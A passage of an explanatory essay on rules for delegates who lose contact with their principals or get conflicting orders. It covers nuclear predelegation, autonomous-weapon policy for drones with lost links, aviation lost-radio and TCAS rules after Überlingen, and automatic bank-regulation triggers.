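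The letters can also go out of date, because nobody can replace them while a submarine is on patrol. Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history site, reports that Tony Blair was irritated to learn in 1997 that a submarine which had sailed shortly before he took office was carrying John Major's letter. If Britain had been destroyed that month, the submarine's crew might have followed the orders of a prime minister whom voters had just removed.

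### How much silence proves

The 1983 rule treated four hours of silence as an attack, but silence alone is a weak trigger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear attack comes on 1 day in 100,000 and always silences the naval radio, while an ordinary fault silences it on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 ordinary failures. A captain who inferred an attack from silence would be right only about 1% of the time.

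In general, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* the chance of silence on a day without one, the chance that a silent day is a day of attack is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

A captain can't do much about *p*, but he can reduce *f* by making a second check. Suppose he also tunes in to a civilian station. An attack would silence it too, and it otherwise goes off the air on 1 day in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, both signals fail by chance on 1 day in a million. Over the 100 million days, both would be silent on 100 days by chance and on 1,000 days because of an attack, so when both are silent the chance of an attack rises to about 91%.

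This depends heavily on the two signals being independent. Both may reach the submarine through the same aerial, in which case one broken cable cuts off both. The table shows what happens as the faults become more closely linked.

| What the captain has checked | Silent days with no attack | Silent days with an attack | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio only | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
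| Both, with independent faults | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Both, where the station is also silent in 1 of every 100 naval radio failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Both, where it is also silent in 1 of every 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both, where they always fail together | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the third row, the station fails in only 1% of naval radio failures, but that is enough to reduce strong evidence to about even odds. Listening to five more stations through the same aerial would add very little, while a check that doesn't use the aerial would add much more.

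Waiting also helps a captain tell an attack from an ordinary radio failure, even without a second radio. If only 1 ordinary failure in 100 lasts as long as four hours, a captain who put the chance of an attack at 1% when contact was lost should put it at about 50% after four hours of silence. A hidden submarine can safely wait that long, but an air-defence commander with bombers approaching doesn't have the time.

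A crisis raises the chance of an attack, but it is also when an enemy is most likely to jam radios without launching anything. If bad news leads the captain to put the chance of an attack today at 1 in 100, silence on the naval radio alone raises it to about 91%. If jamming silences the radio on 1 day in 10, the same silence raises it only to about 9%.

Eisenhower's instructions largely avoided this problem because they required an attack as well as silence. The general in Germany would have known about the tanks from his own troops. The dead telephone line was needed only as evidence that he couldn't ask the president, and it was quite good evidence of that. Civil aviation's rule for pilots who lose their radio infers even less from silence, since it assumes an ordinary fault. Even the 91% probability of an attack in the example would be a poor basis for firing a nuclear missile, because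 about 1 launch in 11 would hit a country that had not attacked. It is a much better basis for opening a letter, provided that the letter doesn't simply order retaliation.

### A drone that loses its link

A weapon can also lose contact with the person who controls it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive distinguished autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and attack targets that no authorised person had already chosen.

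Under the 2012 rule, a drone that lost its link after an operator had picked out one tank could still destroy that tank, but it could not move on to another. The default action was to carry out the last instruction and start nothing new. A lost link was a good trigger here because the rule only restricted what the weapon could do. If the drone wrongly detected a lost link, the operator might miss the chance to destroy a second tank, but the error would not kill anyone.

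People still cite this clause, but the Department of Defense removed it when it replaced the directive's whole text in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no special rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact. Its nearest provision requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a period, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, it can only break off. But the trigger is now the weapon's inability to stay within its limits, so a drone that loses contact while still inside them does not have to stop.

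The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still imposes some of the old clause's limits. If an engineer gives the drone a mode that lets it choose which tanks to attack when the link drops, it counts as an autonomous weapon. Unless an exemption applies, it needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second round of senior approval before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. So the department did not give every drone permission to choose targets when it loses contact. But the definition covers what a weapon is *intended* to do, while the old clause specified what had to happen if contact was lost. The new text covers such accidents more generally, by requiring designers to minimise failures and listing "communications degradation" as one cause.

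The exemptions leave a more serious gap because they don't specify what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. Autonomous weapons that defend a base or a ship against missiles and other equipment are exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them. In 2012 this covered only manned bases and manned platforms. The 2023 text also covers weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, and weapons stationed away from the base they protect. An operator may be supervising these over a radio link, which can fail. The 2012 clause on lost communications wouldn't have filled this gap, since it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, but the problem arises more often when the operator is somewhere else.

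The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

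### What an enemy can do with the default

The main argument for delegating in advance is that requiring live orders gives the enemy an easy target. If only the president can order a nuclear response, an attacker who kills him or cuts his telephone lines may escape retaliation. Similarly, if a drone stops fighting whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it with a jammer, which is cheaper than a missile. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

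For nuclear weapons, though, deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. Eisenhower tolerated the risks of his instructions because he thought Soviet leaders would not knowingly destroy themselves. But he hid the instructions from them, so the instructions could deter a strike on Washington only to the extent that Soviet leaders guessed such instructions existed. Secrecy kept the allies calm but weakened deterrence somewhat. Once an attack had begun, the instructions would still have allowed a faster response, which mattered most in air defence.

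Britain handles this better by making the letters' existence public and keeping their contents secret. An attacker has to allow for an order to retaliate even if the prime minister wrote the opposite. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told Hennessy that he would have decided not to retaliate if the choice had come to him. A prime minister could write that in a letter without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody found out. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to have letters, but it doesn't settle what to put in them, because it has already failed by the time anyone opens one. The University of Oxford's *Dr David Rodin joins discussion on the Letter of Last Resort* recounts that when Radio 4 asked three guests to draft their own letters, the main question was whether to retaliate at all.

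The case against advance delegation is that someone may use the authority by mistake or without justification, and this risk grows with the number of people who hold it. Suppose that each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly concluding that the conditions hold. Over thirty years, the chance that at least one commander makes this mistake is about 19% with seven commanders and about 88% with seventy. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, but the increase shows why Eisenhower was right to resist passing the authority down to local commanders. Passing it down was probably hardest to avoid in air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes plans to use thousands of air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers, and the officers in charge of them would have had little time to check anything.

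There is much less reason to let a submarine captain fire soon after losing contact. He can correct a mistaken delay by firing the next day, but he can't undo a launch. Because the submarine is hard to find, an attacker gains little from a few days' delay, so a rule requiring a week of silence and several independent checks would deter almost as well as one requiring four hours of silence.

Drones are harder to write orders for, because a target may be gone in ten minutes. The War on the Rocks article argues that commanders exercise human judgement before deploying the weapon, when they decide where to send it and what it may attack. That works only while the situation stays roughly as the commander expected. If a column of refugees enters the area an hour after launch, the commander can't alert a drone that has lost its link, so the directive's limits on time and area matter more than its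 approval procedure.

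## Aviation rules for a lost radio and for conflicting instructions

A pilot flying in cloud depends on a controller to keep other aircraft out of the way. The controller issues a clearance, which permits the pilot to fly a given route at a given altitude as far as a named point, called the clearance limit. If the radio fails, the pilot can't ask for the next clearance, and an airliner can't wait a week for contact as a submarine can. American pilots then follow *IFR operations*, section 91.185 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This one-page rule is nearly a complete set of conditional permissions.

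### What the pilot does

If the sky is clear when the radio fails, or clears later, the rule requires the pilot to continue by sight and land "as soon as practicable". A pilot who has to stay in cloud needs a route, an altitude and a time to start descending.

For the route, the pilot takes the first of these that exists:

1. The route in the last clearance. If the controller was steering the aircraft by radar, the pilot flies straight from the place where the radio failed to the point or airway the controller was steering it towards.
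2. The route the controller had told the pilot to expect.
3. The route in the flight plan.

The order prevents conflicts, and the last item prevents a gap, because a pilot on instruments in controlled airspace has always filed a plan.

A pilot who has lost radio contact flies each stretch of the route at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and the one the controller had said to expect. This rule always produces an altitude, and it is never below the minimum that keeps aircraft clear of mountains.

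Suppose a controller assigns a flight 7,000 feet and tells the pilot to expect 9,000 after ten minutes, and then the radio fails. The minimum altitude is 5,000 feet on the first segment of the route and 8,000 on the second, and the aircraft reaches the second segment before the ten minutes are up.

| Stage | Assigned | Minimum | Expected | Altitude flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 7,000 | 5,000 | Not yet due | **7,000** |
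| Second segment, before ten minutes have passed | 7,000 | 8,000 | Not yet due | **8,000** |
| Second segment, after ten minutes | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | **9,000** |

If the minimum on a third segment dropped to 4,000 feet, the pilot would stay at 9,000. If it rose to 11,000, the pilot would climb to 11,000 for that segment and then return to 9,000.

The table assumes that an expected altitude counts only once the expected time arrives. This is the usual reading, but the regulation doesn't state it, and a pilot who read the rule literally could climb to 9,000 feet at once. The usual reading is safer because the controller may have set the ten-minute delay to let another aircraft pass overhead.

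The last instruction covers when to leave the clearance limit. Suppose a flight took off at 2:00 with a filed flying time of 90 minutes, so its estimated arrival time is 3:30. Its clearance limit is a point where an approach to the airport begins, and a tailwind brings it there at 3:20. The pilot circles and starts down as close as possible to 3:30. If the controller had said to expect a further clearance at 3:40, the pilot would circle until then instead. If the limit is not a point where an approach begins, the pilot leaves it at the time the controller said to expect further clearance, or on reaching it if the controller gave no time. The pilot then flies to a point where an approach begins and starts down as close as possible to the estimated arrival time.

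### Why the controller can plan around a silent aircraft

Circling above an airport for ten minutes makes sense for a pilot with a dead radio because the controller is using the same rules. In *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of its manual for pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration commits controllers to handling the flight on the assumption that the pilot is following section 91.185. The controller therefore keeps 7,000 feet clear, then 8,000, then 9,000, and holds other arrivals back around 3:30.

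This works because almost everything the rule depends on is already on record. The controller knows the last clearance, the flight plan and the published minimum altitudes, and can work out the pilot's next move without knowing anything about the pilot. A standard such as "take the safest route home" might suit the pilot better, but the controller would then have to keep other aircraft away from every route a reasonable person might choose.

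The pilot's actions are harder to predict under the clear-weather branch, since the controller may not know that the pilot has come out of the cloud or which airport the pilot will pick. This uncertainty is acceptable because a pilot who can see can avoid other aircraft.

The controller also has to realise that the radio has failed, so the pilot sets the transponder, which answers radar signals, to code 7600, although the FAA warns that the aircraft may be outside radar coverage. Meanwhile the pilot tries to regain contact on the previous frequency, through other ground stations or on the emergency frequency, and listens to the voice channels of navigation beacons. The FAA sets no order for these attempts and advises making them all at once if possible. This is a sensible way to escalate when the delegate doesn't know which equipment has broken.

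The rule doesn't specify which approach a pilot should choose at an airport that has several, or where to go if fog has closed the destination. The FAA admits that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every case and tells pilots to use good judgment in the cases the rules don't cover.

### The emergency clause

An emergency permission overrides all these instructions. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action to depart from any rule in the same part of the code "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report afterwards if the aviation authority asks for one.

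The trigger is broad. The FAA's manual states that a lost radio may or may not be an emergency, depending on the circumstances, and leaves the decision to the pilot. But the clause limits how far the pilot may depart from the rule. If ice is building up on the wings at 9,000 feet, the pilot may descend to warmer air, but must still follow the rest of the rule once the ice has melted.

The duty to report discourages pilots from using the permission unnecessarily, because an official may later ask why the aircraft left 9,000 feet. But the report comes too late to help anyone in the air. When the pilot descends, the controller is still keeping 9,000 feet clear and may have put another aircraft at 7,000. The permission is therefore valuable when the pilot knows something that could not have been known when the rule was written, such as the state of the wings, but more dangerous when safety depends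 on other people correctly predicting what the pilot will do.

### A drone with nobody on board

American rules give the remote pilot of a small drone almost the same authority. *In-flight emergency*, section 107.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the pilot depart from the drone rules as far as an emergency requires, and requires the pilot to report the departure on request. But this permission is nearly useless if the emergency is a lost control link, because the pilot can no longer steer the aircraft.

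The operator has to choose the default action before take-off. Many small drones have a return-to-home function, which typically makes the drone climb to a preset height and fly straight back to its starting point. This works in an open field, but if the preset height is 40 metres and a 50-metre crane is in the way, the drone may hit the crane unless it can detect obstacles. Hovering avoids the crane but runs down the battery, and landing on the spot is unsafe over a motorway.

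The lost-radio rule gives every pilot the same instructions, but two identical drones can have different settings for a lost link. A controller can therefore clear the way for a drone that has lost its link only if the operator has explained beforehand what the drone will do.

### Two orders over Überlingen

The lost-radio rule covers a pilot who has no instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian crew over southern Germany received two incompatible instructions. Their Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow towards Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was crossing its path on the way to Brussels, and both planes were at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

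Both aircraft carried a collision warning system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second.

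| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begin to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obey |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
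| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether they should descend, and then the controller's second order ended the discussion. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet, almost level with each other, and collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

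The controller didn't know that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, because the system sent no message to the ground. He also missed the Boeing's report. Its pilots had begun speaking at the same time, and another aircraft was calling at the second workstation he was covering.

### What the documents told the crews

The Boeing crew had an easier decision, since the controller had given them no order that contradicted TCAS. The Tupolev crew's flight manual treated following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, while one of its tables listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The manual didn't rank these instructions, so the crew faced a conflict like the one over the stranger's $900 invoice.

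The documents that ranked above the flight manual had similar problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, had put a clear warning against flying opposite to an advisory in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots to resolve the danger with their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU found that these procedures did not cover an advisory that came at the same time as a controller's order, which was the most important case. The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow an advisory, but it also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

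ICAO instructed controllers not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory. This rule had a different weakness, because it took effect only if a busy crew sent a radio message within seconds and a busy controller heard it. At Überlingen the crew sent the message, but the controller didn't take it in.

In October 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had correctly advised in a leaflet that a pilot who received conflicting orders should follow the advisory. But the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft, since neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, belonged to the group. As with the Marines' blue card in Beirut, someone had written a workable rule, but the people who needed it were using other documents.

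Clearer written rules might not have prevented the collision, and the BFU also blamed the way Zurich ran its night shift. The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual collision alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn him, but couldn't get through. TCAS is meant to prevent collisions when other safeguards have failed. It was working that night, but the Tupolev's crew had no clear instruction to follow it over the controller.

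### The warning from Japan

A very similar case had occurred seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through the path of one of the airline's DC-10s near Yaizu, Japan. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, the controller told the 747 to descend just as TCAS issued it an instruction to climb. The TCAS instruction to the DC-10 was to descend, so both aircraft descended.

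The 747's captain could see the other aircraft's vapour trail and assumed that the controller had considered the whole situation. The two aircraft, carrying 677 people, missed each other by an estimated 130 feet, and the last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747. Investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its TCAS instruction, it would have been at about 37,800 feet when the aircraft passed, instead of below the DC-10 at about 35,700 feet.

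Aviation Safety Network reports that the Japanese commission named the controller's error and the decision to follow him instead of TCAS as two of the main causes. The commission asked ICAO to give TCAS instructions priority, but its report came out only in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision. The BFU made the same request that October. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

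Pilots must now follow the advisory even if a controller orders the opposite. They may decline only if obeying would clearly endanger the aircraft, and even then they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. For example, a pilot may refuse to climb if the aircraft can't do so safely, but may not descend instead. Seeing the other aircraft doesn't justify ignoring the advisory, because pilots can't judge its movement reliably at high speed and altitude.

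This gives pilots much less freedom than the American emergency clause, with good reason. Ice on the wings affects one aircraft, and its pilot is the best judge of it. TCAS coordinates its advisories between two aircraft, so a pilot who ignores one can cancel out the other crew's evasive action. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS provides. The controller is no better placed, since he may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory.

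### Whether pilots follow the priority rule

ICAO resolved the conflict in its rules, but many pilots still don't follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. For 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, it compared the aircraft's climb or descent with the one the advisory required.

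The summary of Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* classed only 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the share that flew the opposite way at 34%. For orders to climb or descend, FlightGlobal puts it at up to 22%. The 34% and 22% figures probably reflect different ways of scoring the same flights.

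The 38% figure makes pilots look somewhat worse than they are. ICAO allows a pilot five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent at the standard acceleration, so a pilot who follows the training manual exactly will just miss the target at eight seconds. The radar data also came in only every four seconds, so the researchers couldn't time the advisories precisely. Compliance was markedly higher twelve seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and slow reactions can't explain an aircraft descending after a "climb" advisory.

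The implications for the priority rule are less clear. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews disobeyed, so their data don't show how many were following a controller. They also have no comparable figures from before 2003, when compliance may have been worse. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. Manoeuvring against the advisory can still be dangerous in those cases, but it doesn't counteract a manoeuvre that TCAS has ordered another crew to make. That leaves 172 encounters in a year in which the Überlingen mistake was possible.

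The data support the rule's premise, since correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft and incorrect ones reduced it. Airline pilots generally complied better than military, cargo and business-jet crews, which suggests training or practice affects compliance.

Airbus has tried to make compliance with the rule depend less on the pilot. One of its systems helps the crew fly the manoeuvre using the autopilot and guidance on their displays. Another reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, where TCAS can project that an aircraft will keep climbing when it is about to level off safely. Fewer needless advisories should also give crews less reason to distrust later ones.

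## Statutes that fix a regulator's response in advance

A regulator can put off an unwelcome decision for years. Closing a failing bank, for example, angers people immediately, while the cost of leaving it open comes later and falls on others. A legislature that expects its agencies to delay can write their response into the statute, with the legislature as principal and the agency as delegate. The US Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984 and for failing banks in 1991. European Union law also sets a default for slow authorities, but one more generous to applicants. A business that gets no answer to its licence application may treat the licence as granted.

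### Why Congress stopped trusting bank supervisors

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made fixed-rate loans that lasted decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many of them owed more than they owned. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, kept many insolvent thrifts open, partly because the fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. The Board also cut the capital requirement from 5% to 3% and accepted accounting methods that made weak thrifts look stronger.

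Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent thrift have good reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If the regulator closes it now, the insurance fund loses $10 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can make an investment with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. The investment loses money on average, but the owners have nothing to lose by making it. If it succeeds, they have $10 million, and if it fails, the fund pays $40 million. The fund's expected loss is now $20 million, double what it would lose by closing the thrift immediately.

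Politicians sometimes made the delay worse. In April 1987 five senators met regulators to question their treatment of Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had donated to the senators' campaigns. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and the thrift's failure cost more than $2 billion. The thrift crisis as a whole cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Supervisors of ordinary banks had also been slow. Congress's auditor, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), studied 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards at the start of 1988 and found that regulators did not always use the most forceful measures they had. In December 1991 Congress responded with a procedure called prompt corrective action. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) describes it as an attempt to correct the weak oversight of the 1980s.

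### Five categories and a 90-day clock

The statute, which the government publishes on govinfo, sorts banks into five categories by their capital. Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before the insurance fund has to. The statute supplies only one number, requiring the agencies to set the threshold for the lowest category at 2% of total assets or higher. The agencies choose the rest by regulation, and these general thresholds have applied since 2015:

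| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

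The first three ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. They differ in how strictly they define capital. The strictest counts only common equity, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with assets regardless of risk. A bank drops a category if it misses any one threshold, so a bank with 12% total capital but 3.5% leverage is undercapitalised. Small banks may choose a simpler test based on leverage alone.

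In November 2025 the agencies loosened a separate leverage test for banks owned by the largest American groups. Those banks had needed 6% to count as well capitalised, and the new requirement is capped at 4%. The general thresholds in the table did not change.

Some consequences are automatic. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that becomes undercapitalised generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the agency generally has 60 days to act on the plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the agency accepts the plan, the bank generally may not grow, buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. The agency may also impose harsher measures if it finds them necessary.

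At the next level down, the agency must take at least one measure from a list that includes shrinking the bank and dismissing its directors. By default, the agency must make the bank raise capital or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless the agency determines that a measure would not further the statute's purpose. The bank can't give senior executives bonuses or pay rises without the agency's written approval. The same rules apply to an undercapitalised bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out.

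The strictest default applies to critically undercapitalised banks. Within 90 days of a bank falling into that category, its regulator must appoint a receiver, who winds it up or sells it, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. The regulator may do something else only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The regulator must first document why the alternative would better achieve the statute's purpose of resolving banks' problems at the "least possible long-term loss" to the fund. That decision lapses after 90 days, by which time the regulator must make a new one or appoint a receiver or conservator.

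After 270 days the regulator has very little discretion. If the bank remains critically undercapitalised on average over the next calendar quarter, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, is profitable or has sustainably improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The exception also requires the heads of the regulator and the FDIC to both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail, which few officials would want to do for a bank that might soon collapse.

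The statute also lets supervisors act earlier in some cases. After notice and a chance for a hearing, an agency may treat a bank in an unsafe condition roughly as if it were one category lower. The agency can't use this power to move a bank into the lowest category, so it can't start the 90-day period this way, but it can still close a bank on other legal grounds.

### What happened to 569 banks

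No American bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so the financial crisis was the procedure's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, often by merger, with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
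| Open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without first entering the process. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

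This is a poor result for a law meant to protect the fund, but it doesn't prove that the law was useless. A comparison among failed banks can't show how many others the law kept healthy. The 25 banks in the comparison were subject to the same statute, and their managers had the same reasons to avoid its triggers. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid them. The officials also said that the 90-day rule gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

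The bigger problem was that the procedure started too late. A bank's loans can go bad well before its capital falls, because the bank may not yet have recorded the losses. Of the 270 failed banks, 108 skipped the first step and were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they entered the process. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property equalled about 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1% at comparable healthy banks.

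Supervisors had often noticed problems well before a bank failed. In a sample of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had appeared on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% among later failures. Congress had limited how long regulators could delay once a bank's capital ran low, but regulators could still put off acting before then.

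### Silicon Valley Bank, with plenty of capital

Silicon Valley Bank, a much larger bank, failed in 2023 without falling below any of the capital thresholds. It served technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets grew from about $50 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

The bank still looked strong by its capital ratios. The Federal Reserve, its supervisor, found in an April 2023 review that the bank and its parent company had exceeded their capital requirements from 2017 through 2022. At the end of 2022 the parent's common equity ratio was 12.1%, nearly double the 6.5% that a bank needs to count as well capitalised.

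That ratio excluded losses on bonds the bank had not sold. Counting losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale would have reduced the ratio to 10.4%, which was still ample. The bank classed most of its bonds as held to maturity, and those had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its total equity of $15.5 billion. The bank would therefore have breached a capital trigger based on market prices.

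Section 38 requires an inspector general's review whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), written to meet that requirement, describes how the bank collapsed. On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. About 94% of deposits were uninsured, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly. The next day they asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. The bank faced requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed it that day. The FDIC later estimated the loss at $16.1 billion.

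Even a 90-day clock would have been far too slow by then, but supervisors had received earlier warnings. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the April review, notes that an internal report in June 2022 listed the bank's parent among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, with no larger bank ranked above it. Supervisors did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022. In his letter introducing the review, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)).

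### Would more triggers help?

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers besides capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans or its stock of assets it can sell quickly. It also surveyed supervisors, researchers and bankers, and 23 of 29 wanted to change the procedure. The most popular options were adjusting the capital thresholds for each bank's risk, raising all the thresholds, and adding another trigger. Of the 28 who answered a question about a loan-quality trigger, 26 thought it would improve the procedure.

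The FDIC was more sceptical, warning that triggers not based on capital "appear to have greater risk of unintended consequences". In the 1990s the agencies had tried to measure how heavily a bank concentrated its lending, but could not make the measure reliable enough. Congress had also originally wanted numerical standards for loan quality and earnings, but in 1994 it instead gave the agencies wide discretion, which they made little use of.

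A trigger that catches more failing banks will usually catch more healthy ones too. In an invented example, 200 of 8,000 banks will fail within two years, and a new trigger catches 80% of them and 5% of the others, which is 160 failing banks and 390 healthy ones. If the response were public, depositors might withdraw their money from some of the 390, and investors might refuse them capital when they needed it.

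Silicon Valley Bank shows that much also depends on where the threshold is set. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive a 30-day outflow. The bank's parent was not yet subject to this test, but the Federal Reserve calculated that it would have failed the full version in every month from March 2022 to February 2023 and passed the milder version planned for companies of its type every time. Meeting the full test would not have saved the bank from the run, because the shortfall in February was about $14 billion and customers asked to withdraw ten times as much. But a failed test in March 2022 would have given supervisors a reason to step in a year earlier.

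Discretion is useful because examiners know things about a bank that a ratio misses. But in 2008 and again in 2022, examiners knew about the problems and still acted late. A sensible compromise would be to attach mild consequences to early triggers. For example, when a bank's bad loans pass a set level, its supervisor could have 90 days to take formal action or write down why none is needed. Supervisors would then have to write explanations for the 390 healthy banks in the earlier example, which is tedious but much less harmful than issuing 390 public orders.

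Regulators discussed possible changes after GAO's review, and their report listed further steps to consider, according to a summary on the Australian site CLMR, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). But the December 2024 edition of the statute shows no amendments after 2010, and the triggers still depend on capital. The agencies may add capital measures themselves, but a liquidity trigger would probably need an act of Congress.

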